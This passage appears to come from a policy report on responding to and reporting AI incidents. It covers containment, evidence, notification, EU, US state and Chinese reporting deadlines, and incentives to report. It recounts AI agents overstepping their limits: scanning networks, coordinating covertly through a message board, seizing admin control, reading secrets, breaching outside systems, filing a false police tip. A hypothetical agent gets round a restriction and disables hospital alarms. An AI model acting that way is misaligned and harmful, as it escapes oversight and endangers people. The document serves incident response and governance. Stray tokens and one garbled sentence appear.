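The first severity rating is better based on which controls the agent has got past and what it can now reach than on the final damage, which nobody knows yet. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were scanning the research network and using a server as a message board. That activity would have rated high on a scale based on access but low on one based on damage, because no outsider had reported harm from it. With a high rating, the evaluation might have stopped two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

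Who sets the rating also matters. A team running an evaluation usually wants to finish it, so a team that can lower the rating by itself has both the authority and a motive to carry on.

### Stopping an agent and keeping the evidence

Shutting down a computer can destroy the best evidence of what an agent was doing. It erases the computer's working memory, including the list of running programs, open network connections and perhaps the text the agent was working from. But an agent left running while responders save this evidence can do more harm. Between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and its first shutdowns, agents read an average of about 170 stored secrets an hour.

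Responders can contain an AI agent without immediately shutting down the machine it runs on. The agent's software repeatedly sends the current situation to a model, receives the next action and carries it out. If the operator withholds the model's reply, the agent can't choose another action, but its files and memory stay in place. Programs it has already started may keep running, so responders also need to cut the machine's network connections. They can then copy the memory and disks before shutting the machine down.

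If preserving evidence would take too long and outsiders may still be suffering harm, responders should shut the machine down and accept the loss. An incomplete record makes the investigation harder, but the people being attacked never agreed to take part in a test. The exception is a system that is dangerous to stop suddenly, such as an agent that controls pumps or is halfway through rewriting a database. Engineers need to work out a safe state for such a system beforehand.

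Continuous logging removes much of the conflict. Hoefer notes that the agencies call for tamper-resistant logs, which an intruder can't quietly alter. In practice this means sending each entry straight to storage that the agent can't reach. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a server in July, and investigators can't fully trust any record that existed only there. An operator that discards a single-use server also loses its logs unless it has already copied them elsewhere.

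Sidhu and colleagues propose preserving organisational records as well as technical ones. Technical records include the agent's actions, users' interactions with the system and changes to tasks or permissions. Organisational records cover design changes, safeguards, approvals and how staff were supposed to escalate problems. OpenAI's logs could show that agents had exchanged messages, but only records of who told whom could explain why the company's leaders didn't know about them. Keeping these records raises privacy concerns because logs may contain users' conversations. A short routine retention period is reasonable, as long as deletion of the relevant records stops automatically when an incident is opened.

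To contain an incident after stopping the first agent, responders still have to find other agents running the same model, replace every credential the first agent could have read, and remove any accounts or programs it left behind. Ten days after its 19 July alert, OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a version from the same model family.

### Telling the people affected

The first notice to an affected organisation doesn't need to explain the cause. Philadelphia's police could have acted on a message of three short sentences: "An AI model submitted a tip through your website on 18 July. The tip is false. We are checking for others." If an agent stole credentials, the message should identify them and give the dates they were used, so the owner can replace them and search its logs. The developer can send corrections later.

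The incident lead should be able to send this notice before the investigation finishes, and should confirm that a suitable person has read it. OpenAI's email about Medicare went to a general public inbox, and the police tip shows that organisations don't read everything they receive.

Deciding when to publish the details of an incident is separate from deciding when to tell the affected organisations. After Anthropic's disclosure, the leaders of the White House task force demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", according to Curi and colleagues. They also expected Anthropic to provide remediation to affected organisations and any harmed Americans, but did not say what would happen if a company did not comply. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Immediate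 public disclosure could help other attackers if the weakness has not been fixed. It makes more sense to tell the system's owner at once and publish the details after giving them a short, fixed time to repair it.

### Finding the cause and restarting

All four break-ins that Anthropic reported by September happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. The pattern across the four cases pointed to the shared partner and to the lack of any check that the test environment matched its description. An investigator who looked at only one case might have blamed the model's judgement or a single faulty setting.

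The immediate cause of the visa application incident was a practice form that didn't load. An investigator should also ask why the model could reach the real form, why it treated submitting that form as acceptable, and why nobody noticed for months. Each answer leads to a different repair. Zhang and colleagues recommend blameless postmortems, which look for failures without punishing the staff involved, because the people closest to an incident will then speak more honestly. An engineer who dismissed an alert, for example, is more likely to admit it if they don't feel they need a lawyer first. This shouldn't excuse executives who ignored a clear warning.

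The first explanation may also be wrong, as OpenAI's July account of its agents' motive apparently was. A developer that restarts based on that explanation may have fixed the wrong problem.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July was premature, because agents were back on the internet within about a day. Before a restart, someone who didn't design the repair should try to get past it. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls, but would use AI only where an agent that exceeded its instructions couldn't harm critical systems. Staff should also replay the original events to see whether the monitors now raise an alarm, and check that the shutdown mechanism works. The developer should then restart a few agents instead of a thousand.

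The agencies want independent auditors to assess these controls too. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when established cybersecurity firms are available. Those firms have more experience tracing intrusions, while METR and Redwood know more about why a model might have behaved as it did.

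### What can be undone

How much a developer can repair depends on who controls the computer that runs the model.

| | Misuse of a model on the developer's servers | Stolen weights | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | The developer, for one user or everyone | Whoever controls the thief's machines | The developer, as long as the agent needs its servers |
| What responders can reverse | Access, and the safeguard that failed | The security flaw and any stolen credentials | The agent's permissions, and changes to systems with clean backups |
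| What they can't reverse | Instructions the user already has, and harm already done | The thief's possession of a copy | Disclosure of data, and any copy of the weights outside |
| Who else must act | The intended victims | Police, cloud providers and likely targets | Owners of affected systems and cloud providers |

When someone misuses a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can block the account and change the safeguards for all users within hours. In a milder case described by Zhang and colleagues, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after a problem with their content. But a user who has already saved instructions for attacking a water system no longer needs the account, so Birch has to warn the water company as well as block the user.

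Stolen weights are harder to deal with than a stolen password, which stops working when its owner changes it because a server checks the password at each login. Weights are files, and the model runs on any suitable computer that holds them without such a check, so its developer can't switch it off or force an update. The same is true of weights that a developer publishes deliberately. The developer can delete its own download page and ask others to delete their copies, but it can't find every copy or confirm that anyone complied. People may also have removed the model's safeguards and shared their altered versions.

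After a theft, responders can close the route the thief used, help police seize known copies and ask cloud providers to look for the model on their machines. Large models need a lot of computing power, which may make a thief's use easier to detect, but a well-equipped state could run one privately. Likely targets should assume that the thief can use all of the model's capabilities. Developers that publish a model's weights make their main safety decision before release.

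Loss of control can begin while the developer is still able to stop the AI, then become as hard to contain as a theft of model weights. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. In July 2026, OpenAI could still stop its agents by ending their runs. If an agent had copied its weights to outside computers and kept running there, responders would have faced the same problem as with stolen weights, but with no thief to arrest. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

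### When governments have to act

A developer can shut down its own servers, but it has no power to search someone else's, compel a cloud provider to disconnect a customer or arrest a thief. Governments have to act when a response needs such powers, when harm spreads across several organisations, or when the developer can't or won't contain the incident itself.

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which loss of control over an AI model should trigger an emergency response, and no common framework for recognising it. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments improve the tracking of computing resources, consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who disclose risks, and that developers write escalation plans and prepare containment measures they can use quickly.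 A sensible threshold would include any credible sign that a model is running outside its developer's control, because containment may no longer be possible by the time there are casualties.

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) says that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise but lack the national security expertise and commercial incentives to manage risks to the country. It judges that the White House's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about legal authority and implementation. CNAS recommends contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, response playbooks that CISA would update with AI companies, and a system for learning from each incident. It also advises working with other countries, including adversaries, on real-time response, which is sensible because an agent can easily use servers in several countries.

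Federal preparation has since advanced unevenly. The Action Plan told the government to build AI into its existing incident response doctrine. In May 2026, NIST's Raunak and Cihon gave a presentation on the subject subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space". The October practices are far more specific about what developers should do, but they are voluntary and don't give any agency the power to order a shutdown. The White House task force calls notification and remediation "not optional" but hasn't said how it would enforce either. Developers still know best how to stop their models, so an official with the power to order a shutdown would probably need their help.

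China's approach builds on its general emergency system. The Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: prevention (including preparation), monitoring for early signs of trouble, response and recovery. Authorities have used this system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. In February 2025, a national plan listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that require monitoring and prevention. TC260 then applied the four phases to generative AI in the guidelines that contain its severity levels.

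Zhang and colleagues suggest what each phase could involve for frontier AI:

- For prevention, developers would set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, share information about threats and open direct channels to the authorities.
- For monitoring, they would test models regularly, while cloud providers and officials watched for signs that an AI was copying itself.
- For response, developers would restrict access to a dangerous model, including by their own staff. Cloud providers could withdraw the hardware it was using, and experts vetted in advance could help to repair it.
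- For recovery, developers would hold blameless postmortems, revise their safeguards and rehearse past incidents and near misses.

These are proposals, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's current preparations underdeveloped. Most of the country's AI rules deal with content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. In early 2026, regulators quickly restricted the use of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, at government agencies and state-owned enterprises over data security concerns. But telling state bodies to stop using a product is much easier than stopping a model that is already running on private machines abroad.

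A standing emergency system like China's gives officials an established way to mobilise hospitals, police and infrastructure operators, whatever caused the emergency. The US practices deal in more detail with the AI agent. Responding to a serious loss of control would require both, and neither country has shown publicly that it could contain one.

### Drills and preparedness

Drills can reveal problems before an incident, such as an out-of-date phone number or two managers who each expect the other to order a shutdown. The US agencies tell developers to rehearse detection, response, recovery and reporting. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for developers, and CNAS wants government, companies and non-profits to practise together.

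CISA has run at least one such exercise, a four-hour session with the private sector that simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Participants looked for opportunities to share information and worked on how government and companies should deal with each other. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

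Discussions like these can clarify who should call whom, but they are weak evidence that anyone could stop an agent in time. There is little public evidence on whether organisations that hold such discussions respond faster or lose less data. Discussing a cyberattack also may not prepare a developer for an incident in which its own agent is the attacker.

The real incidents of 2026 are better evidence of preparedness, and most of that evidence is discouraging. For example, OpenAI's shutdown was slow, and Anthropic's discoveries came late. The main exception was Hugging Face, which contained an unknown attacker.

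A more demanding drill would measure performance. Birch could release a harmless agent into an isolated copy of its systems on a Saturday night, without telling the staff on call, and have it try to reach a forbidden server. Observers would time the alert, the decision and the shutdown, then check whether the logs were complete and whether the first notice reached a real person at the water company. In the next drill, Birch could make the executive with authority over the project unreachable and see whether anyone else was willing to stop the agent.

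## Filing a report: who must tell whom, and how fast

Once a developer decides that an event is reportable, it must work out which authority to tell, what to say and how long it has. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The table gives the main duties in the EU, California and New York as of December 2026.

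| | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act), from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or in some cases the AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
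| Clock starts | Under the Code of Practice, when the provider learns that its model was involved | When the provider, or sometimes the deployer, learns of the incident | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer reasonably believes, or determines, that an incident occurred |
| First deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | As soon as a link is likely, and within 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
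| First report contains | Under the Code, seven items, including the harm, the chain of events and the response | What the provider knows; a complete report must follow | The date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether internal use was involved | The date, why the event qualifies and a short plain statement |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 protects trade secrets and other sensitive information | Article 78 | Exempt from the state's public records law | The state's records law protects trade secrets |
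| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The EU's duty for general-purpose models

Both EU duties concern "serious incidents", so they are easy to confuse. Article 55 applies to companies such as OpenAI that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 73 applies to companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. The Act calls both kinds of company "providers", and one company can be both.

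*Article 55* requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It doesn't set a number of days. The days come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which bases them on the kind of harm:

- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights.
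- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

A failed power grid has a shorter reporting deadline than a death. This is presumably because everyone notices a power failure at once and more failures may follow, whereas it can take a while to connect a death with a model.

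The developer must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even without proof. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI connected the Hugging Face breach with its own test. If the five-day rule applied, its first report was due by 25 July.

The first report covers seven items: the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response, and anything the developer thinks the authorities should do. Root cause analysis and related patterns, such as data on near misses, can come later. If the developer doesn't know something yet, it records the gap. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

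"Resolved" means the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the remaining systemic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident is resolved, so it has some control over when the final report is due, but it must still send updates every four weeks until then.

Developers that haven't signed the Code must still report without undue delay and show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means. They could argue that three weeks is a reasonable time to report a death, but that would be awkward when their competitors have promised to do it within ten days.

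Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone meets these deadlines. Hennis notes that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had reported the takeover of a German wiki, but didn't say when the report was filed or which article applied. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before they said anything publicly.

The AI Office can also ask for more than a company chooses to send. It sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny.

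### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets similar deadlines: two days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law, ten for a death and 15 for everything else. It sets no separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches. The reporting period can also start when the deployer (the organisation using the system) learns of the incident, so a supplier may lose several days if the deployer is slow to pass on the news.

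Reports normally go to the national authority of the country where the incident occurred. They go to the AI Office instead when the same company, or group of companies, built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The AI Office also receives reports about AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This gives a provider that wants to experiment with the faulty system a good reason to file early.

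The duty currently applies to almost nothing. Amendments published in July 2026 delayed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for products already covered by EU safety law. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't delay. Formally, suppliers have therefore had to report incidents involving high-risk systems since 2 August 2026, more than a year before the rules that identify those systems apply. The sensible reading is that the duty has no practical effect until then.

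Guidance was also late: the Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) dates from that September. It describes the duty as an early warning system for national authorities and covers only high-risk systems, so frontier developers must find advice on Article 55 elsewhere. The maximum fine for breaching Article 73, given in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, is the same as for Article 55.

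### California and New York

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, describes two deadlines. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

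Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* presents the faster rule as an exception to the 15-day rule, but the committee lists them as separate duties. A developer in an emergency should follow both rules, because a call to the police may not count as a report to the Office of Emergency Services.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already happened. If a developer learns that its model may well get someone killed the next day, this rule might not require it to warn anyone, though it clearly should.

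Developers file through a secure online portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can use it too, so a hospital or a water company could report an incident before the developer does. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

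The public can't obtain incident reports through a records request, but the office or the state attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must strongly consider trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

California's penalties are small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. Embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits may still give California's law some force, but the fine alone probably won't.

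New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Descriptions of when the 72 hours start have varied. Under the bill that legislators originally passed, they started once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, but Hochul's announcement at the signing counted from when the developer determined that one had. A cautious company would use the earlier date.

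New York's deadline is more demanding than Europe's for a death, which the Code gives developers ten days to report, but not for a failed power grid, which the Code requires them to report within two days. New York might not require a report of a grid failure at all if nobody is hurt. Foxxelabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes the New York deadline as more demanding than Europe's, which is true only for some incidents.

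### The federal demand and the FRONTIER Act

The US federal government has issued voluntary guidance and demanded disclosure, and members of Congress have introduced a bill, but none of these creates a legal duty to report. The guidance includes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA.

The demand came from the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as the group's first "action" and reports that Anthropic's stray visa applications prompted it. The group warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A developer that ignored the demand would risk its relations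 with the government, and perhaps its federal contracts, but it wouldn't be breaking a reporting law.

Developers will also find "immediately" hard to obey unless they know which events count, whom to call and whether to call before confirming anything. At its first formal meeting, a few days after the demand, the task force gave this problem to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering and one of its four leaders. Hoefer reports that Michael's process is meant to cover breaches, hacks and other incidents.

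Michael's process may cover more than the guidance does. The task force is interested in jailbreaks, for example, but the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directs. An event could therefore belong in one federal channel and not the other. The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

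Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require certain large developers to report serious safety incidents, have risk-management frameworks and undergo independent audits. RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, expects Congress to keep debating the thresholds, deadlines, enforcement and preemption (whether the federal law would replace state laws). Until Congress settles preemption, developers have to prepare for New York's deadline without knowing how long it will apply.

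### China

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than any in the table. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a significant incident, and most other network operators have four. They can send the basic facts first and add the cause later, but must file a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. These rules were written for networks, so they fit an attack on an AI developer better than harm that the developer's AI agent causes elsewhere.

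### A fatal incident under three clocks

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital group uses an agent from Birch, the invented developer, to tidy up its software in Dublin, Los Angeles and Buffalo. Birch has signed the Code of Practice. The agent has been told to stay away from live patient-monitoring systems. On the night of Monday 1 March, a patient in Dublin dies after a bedside alarm fails to sound.

Nobody suspects the agent at first. On Thursday 4 March, a hospital engineer finds the agent's account in the alarm server's logs and calls Birch. At ten the next morning, Birch's responders confirm that the agent got around a restriction and changed the alarm settings. On Tuesday 9 March, Birch's lawyers conclude that this was a loss of control that caused a death, which is reportable in both states. On 30 March, the hospital's inquiry finds that a working alarm would probably have saved the patient.

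Birch could argue for any of these four dates as the start of the clock:

| Clock starts | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 10 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: the hospital calls | 7 March | 14 March | 19 March |
| 5 March: Birch confirms what the agent did | 8 March | 15 March | 20 March |
| 9 March: lawyers decide that it qualifies | 12 March | 19 March | 24 March |
| 30 March: the inquiry reports on the cause | 2 April | 9 April | 14 April |

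When a company must file depends more on which starting date it uses than on which state's law applies. New York's deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, but the earliest and latest starting dates are 26 days apart. A company that counts from the latest date in New York would therefore file two weeks later than one that counts from the earliest date in California.

Under the Code, 5 March is the latest date that Birch could reasonably defend, because by then it had good grounds to suspect its model. It is also the safest choice in New York. California's wording is more open to argument because the incident there is a loss of control "causing death". A lawyer could argue that Birch hadn't discovered such an incident until it knew what caused the death. A regulator should reject that reading, because it would reward a company for investigating slowly.

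It is also unclear whether the agent's entry into the alarm server counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. If it does, the Code allows five days instead of ten, so Birch's report is due on 10 March.

There is also a more urgent problem. On 5 March, Birch learns that the agent had access to the alarms in Los Angeles and Buffalo, where some may still be off. It should phone the hospitals before it thinks about any authority, since a nurse can test an alarm in a minute. A sensible timetable from that point would look like this:

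| Date | What Birch does | Which duty this meets |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March | Stops the agent everywhere and phones all the hospitals | None; this is incident response |
| Saturday 6 March, by 10:00 | Warns public safety authorities that alarms may be off | California's 24-hour rule |
| Monday 8 March, by 10:00 | Sends a first report to New York, California and the AI Office | New York's 72 hours, California's 15 days and the Code's first deadline |
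| 5 April and 3 May | Updates the AI Office and amends the California report | The Code's four-weekly updates; California allows amendments but doesn't require them |
| 14 May | Completes the repair and assesses the remaining risk | The incident is now resolved under the Code |
| 13 July at the latest | Sends the AI Office a final report | The Code's 60-day limit |

The final report could therefore arrive 134 days after the death. That would be far too late for a warning, but it's a reasonable amount of time to find out why an agent ignored its instructions.

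Article 73 might add nothing here, even after 2028. If the alarm system is a medical device with its own high-risk AI, the Act requires its supplier to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The death would fall under the EU's separate medical device rules.

### When a company "discovers" something

The timetable assumes that Birch's responders tell the people who file reports. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July response still didn't know about the agents' message board eight days after responders had identified it. Those eight days are longer than New York's deadline and the Code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach. If a company counts as knowing only what its executives know, bad internal communication gives it extra time to report. The clock should start when anyone whose job includes responding to incidents has reasonable grounds to suspect that one has occurred.

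It is harder to decide when a company discovered an incident if an alert goes unread for months. A monitor might flag a transcript in May that no person opens until September. If the monitor flags millions of transcripts and nearly all are harmless, it would be unfair to say the company discovered the incident in May. But if an incident counts as discovered only once a person reads the alert, companies with fewer reviewers get more time to report. A law could set a deadline for reviewing the most serious alerts, separate from the deadline for reporting.

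Authorities could also make late reports easier to identify by asking for four dates: when the event happened, when the first alert came, when a person confirmed it, and when the company decided that it was reportable. Hoefer finds at least three different dates in the case of the false police tip, for the event, its detection and the notice to the police. California's form requires the date of the incident, and the Code requires when it started and ended. Neither requires the date on which the developer discovered the incident, although California's deadline runs from that date. An official reading a report that contained only the required items couldn't tell whether it was late.

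### Why the first notice should be short

Companies can fairly object that a report written in three days will contain mistakes. OpenAI's July 2026 account, for example, was right about which models were responsible but apparently wrong about their motive. An authority that demanded a full analysis then would probably have been told the wrong motive and might have passed it on to other developers.

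The objection is about analysis, though, and a warning needs little of it. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face gave users useful advice while admitting how much it still didn't know.

Birch's notice on 8 March could be just as brief:

> A patient died in Dublin on 1 March after a bedside alarm failed to sound. Our agent had changed that alarm's settings without instruction. We confirmed this on 5 March and stopped the agent at every site. We don't yet know why it made the change or whether the change caused the death. Other hospitals that use the agent should test their alarms now. We will send an update by 12 March.

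Birch's responders had to establish nearly everything in it anyway to contain the incident, so writing it should take minutes. An official can act on it the same day by asking which other hospitals use the agent. California's form needs only a little more. The Code's seven items take longer, but Birch can mark the ones it can't answer yet. Article 73 also lets a provider start with an incomplete report.

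Readers of a short notice may treat a first guess as a finding, especially if the notice travels between agencies without the later corrections. Birch should therefore separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and put each correction at the top of the next update. The authority's form ought to help. The Commission published its form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. One would expect such a form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, act legal remarks. Without that field, an official who opens Birch's file in June may not realise they are reading the March version.

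## Compulsory or voluntary reporting, and protection for those who report

Even where the law requires developers to report incidents, the authority usually relies on them to tell it that something happened, so a developer can avoid reporting an incident by hiding it. Whether developers report therefore depends heavily on what they expect to lose by speaking up or keeping quiet.

### A model of the decision

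Suppose a self-interested developer discovers an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Reporting it costs R, which covers staff time, bad publicity and any penalties or lawsuits. Concealing it costs nothing unless the incident comes to light, and then it costs C, which is larger than R because it includes the consequences of the cover-up. If the chance of exposure is p, concealment costs p × C on average. The developer therefore reports only if R is less than p × C, or equivalently, if p is greater than R ÷ C.

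Suppose a developer would lose 10 units by reporting an incident (R) and 40 if it concealed the incident and was exposed (C). It reports only if the chance of exposure is above 25%. A safe harbour limits penalties or the legal use of a report when the reporter meets set conditions. If it cuts R to 4, the threshold falls to 10%.

A government could get the same 10% threshold by keeping R the same and raising C to 100. A legal duty to report raises C by adding a penalty for concealment, but a small penalty makes little difference. Raising C from 40 to 45 lowers the threshold only from 25% to about 22%, and California's maximum fine of $1 million would probably have a similarly small effect on a large developer. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, neither the safe harbour nor the larger penalty is enough, and the government would do better to make exposure more likely, for example by auditing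 developers' logs.

The model assumes that the developer knows about the incident. But a company that doesn't search its records may never learn of an incident it would have to report, and a harsh reporting rule gives it a reason not to search. The model also treats reporting as all or nothing, but a company can file a report that leaves out the worst part. Finally, the model treats the company as one person, but the engineer who found the problem may want to report it while the lawyer who would have to defend the company may not.

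It also leaves out how protection affects the care a developer takes beforehand. Suppose a precaution costing 7 would have prevented the incident, and the chance of exposure is 50%. Without a safe harbour, the developer would report the incident at a cost of 10, since concealing it would cost 20 on average. The precaution is therefore worth buying. With the safe harbour, the incident costs only 4, so the developer saves 3 by skipping the precaution. The developer would report any incident under either rule, so the only effect of the safe harbour here is to add an incident. One remedy is to deny protection to developers that skipped basic precautions, which puts the cost of the incident back at 10.

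### Aviation's protected reports

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1975, after an airliner hit a mountain because of a misunderstanding that had nearly killed another crew. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does have the power to take enforcement action, but federal regulations bar it from using the reports to do so. The programme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake from another source, such as a controller, it can record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days. This applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot had no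 violation in the previous five years.

This arrangement leaves pilots with little to lose by reporting. It also makes the consequences much less severe if a mistake comes to light after the pilot has reported it, so filing works like insurance. Pilots who think somebody saw their mistake have the most reason to file. This incentive probably helps explain the system's popularity, but it also makes the number of reports a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

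The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports, or roughly 40,000 a year on average, according to Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. It also provided safety information that was unavailable elsewhere. Wei and Heim attribute its success to the limits on enforcement, the removal of identities from reports, NASA's independence and the FAA's early consultation with the industry.

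A similar design did badly on US railways. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Legal protection and a trusted recipient were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part.

AI may be more like rail than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. ASRS mainly protects individuals from losing a licence, which AI engineers don't have. The tester who found Alder's maintenance-log trick would fear Alder more than the government.

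### Drug side effects

Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects voluntarily. The reports are usually confidential and carry little risk of punishment, so R in the model is small. Even so, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) found a median under-reporting rate of 94% across 37 studies that compared the reports with other evidence of how many side effects had occurred. In general practice the rate for serious reactions was lower, but still 80%.

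The model can explain this, because doctors who don't report are very unlikely to face consequences. When p × C is close to zero, even ten minutes of paperwork is enough to deter them from reporting. A safe harbour would do little here, since doctors have little to be protected from. A shorter form would help more, as would telling doctors what came of their reports.

Companies behave differently when they are required to report. One analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimates that medical device manufacturers, which must report by law, submit about 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. That figure is a share of the reports received and doesn't measure how many incidents the manufacturers missed. A manufacturer often learns of a failure only if a doctor or patient reports it. A developer that sells access to its model is in a similar position when the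 harm happens in a customer's hospital.

The drug studies were possible because researchers could count side effects independently of the reports. An AI authority could similarly examine a random sample of a developer's logs and check how many of the reportable events it found had been reported by the developer.

### Automated vehicles and Cruise

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA has revised the order several times, and the 2025 version allows five days and no longer requires reports of automated-vehicle crashes that cause only property damage below $1,000.

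The order gave NHTSA crash reports that it would otherwise have had to collect piecemeal. But NHTSA warns against using the totals to compare companies, partly because some manufacturers' vehicles transmit crash data automatically, while other manufacturers may not learn of a crash until someone complains. A company can therefore look more dangerous than others just because it detects more of its crashes.

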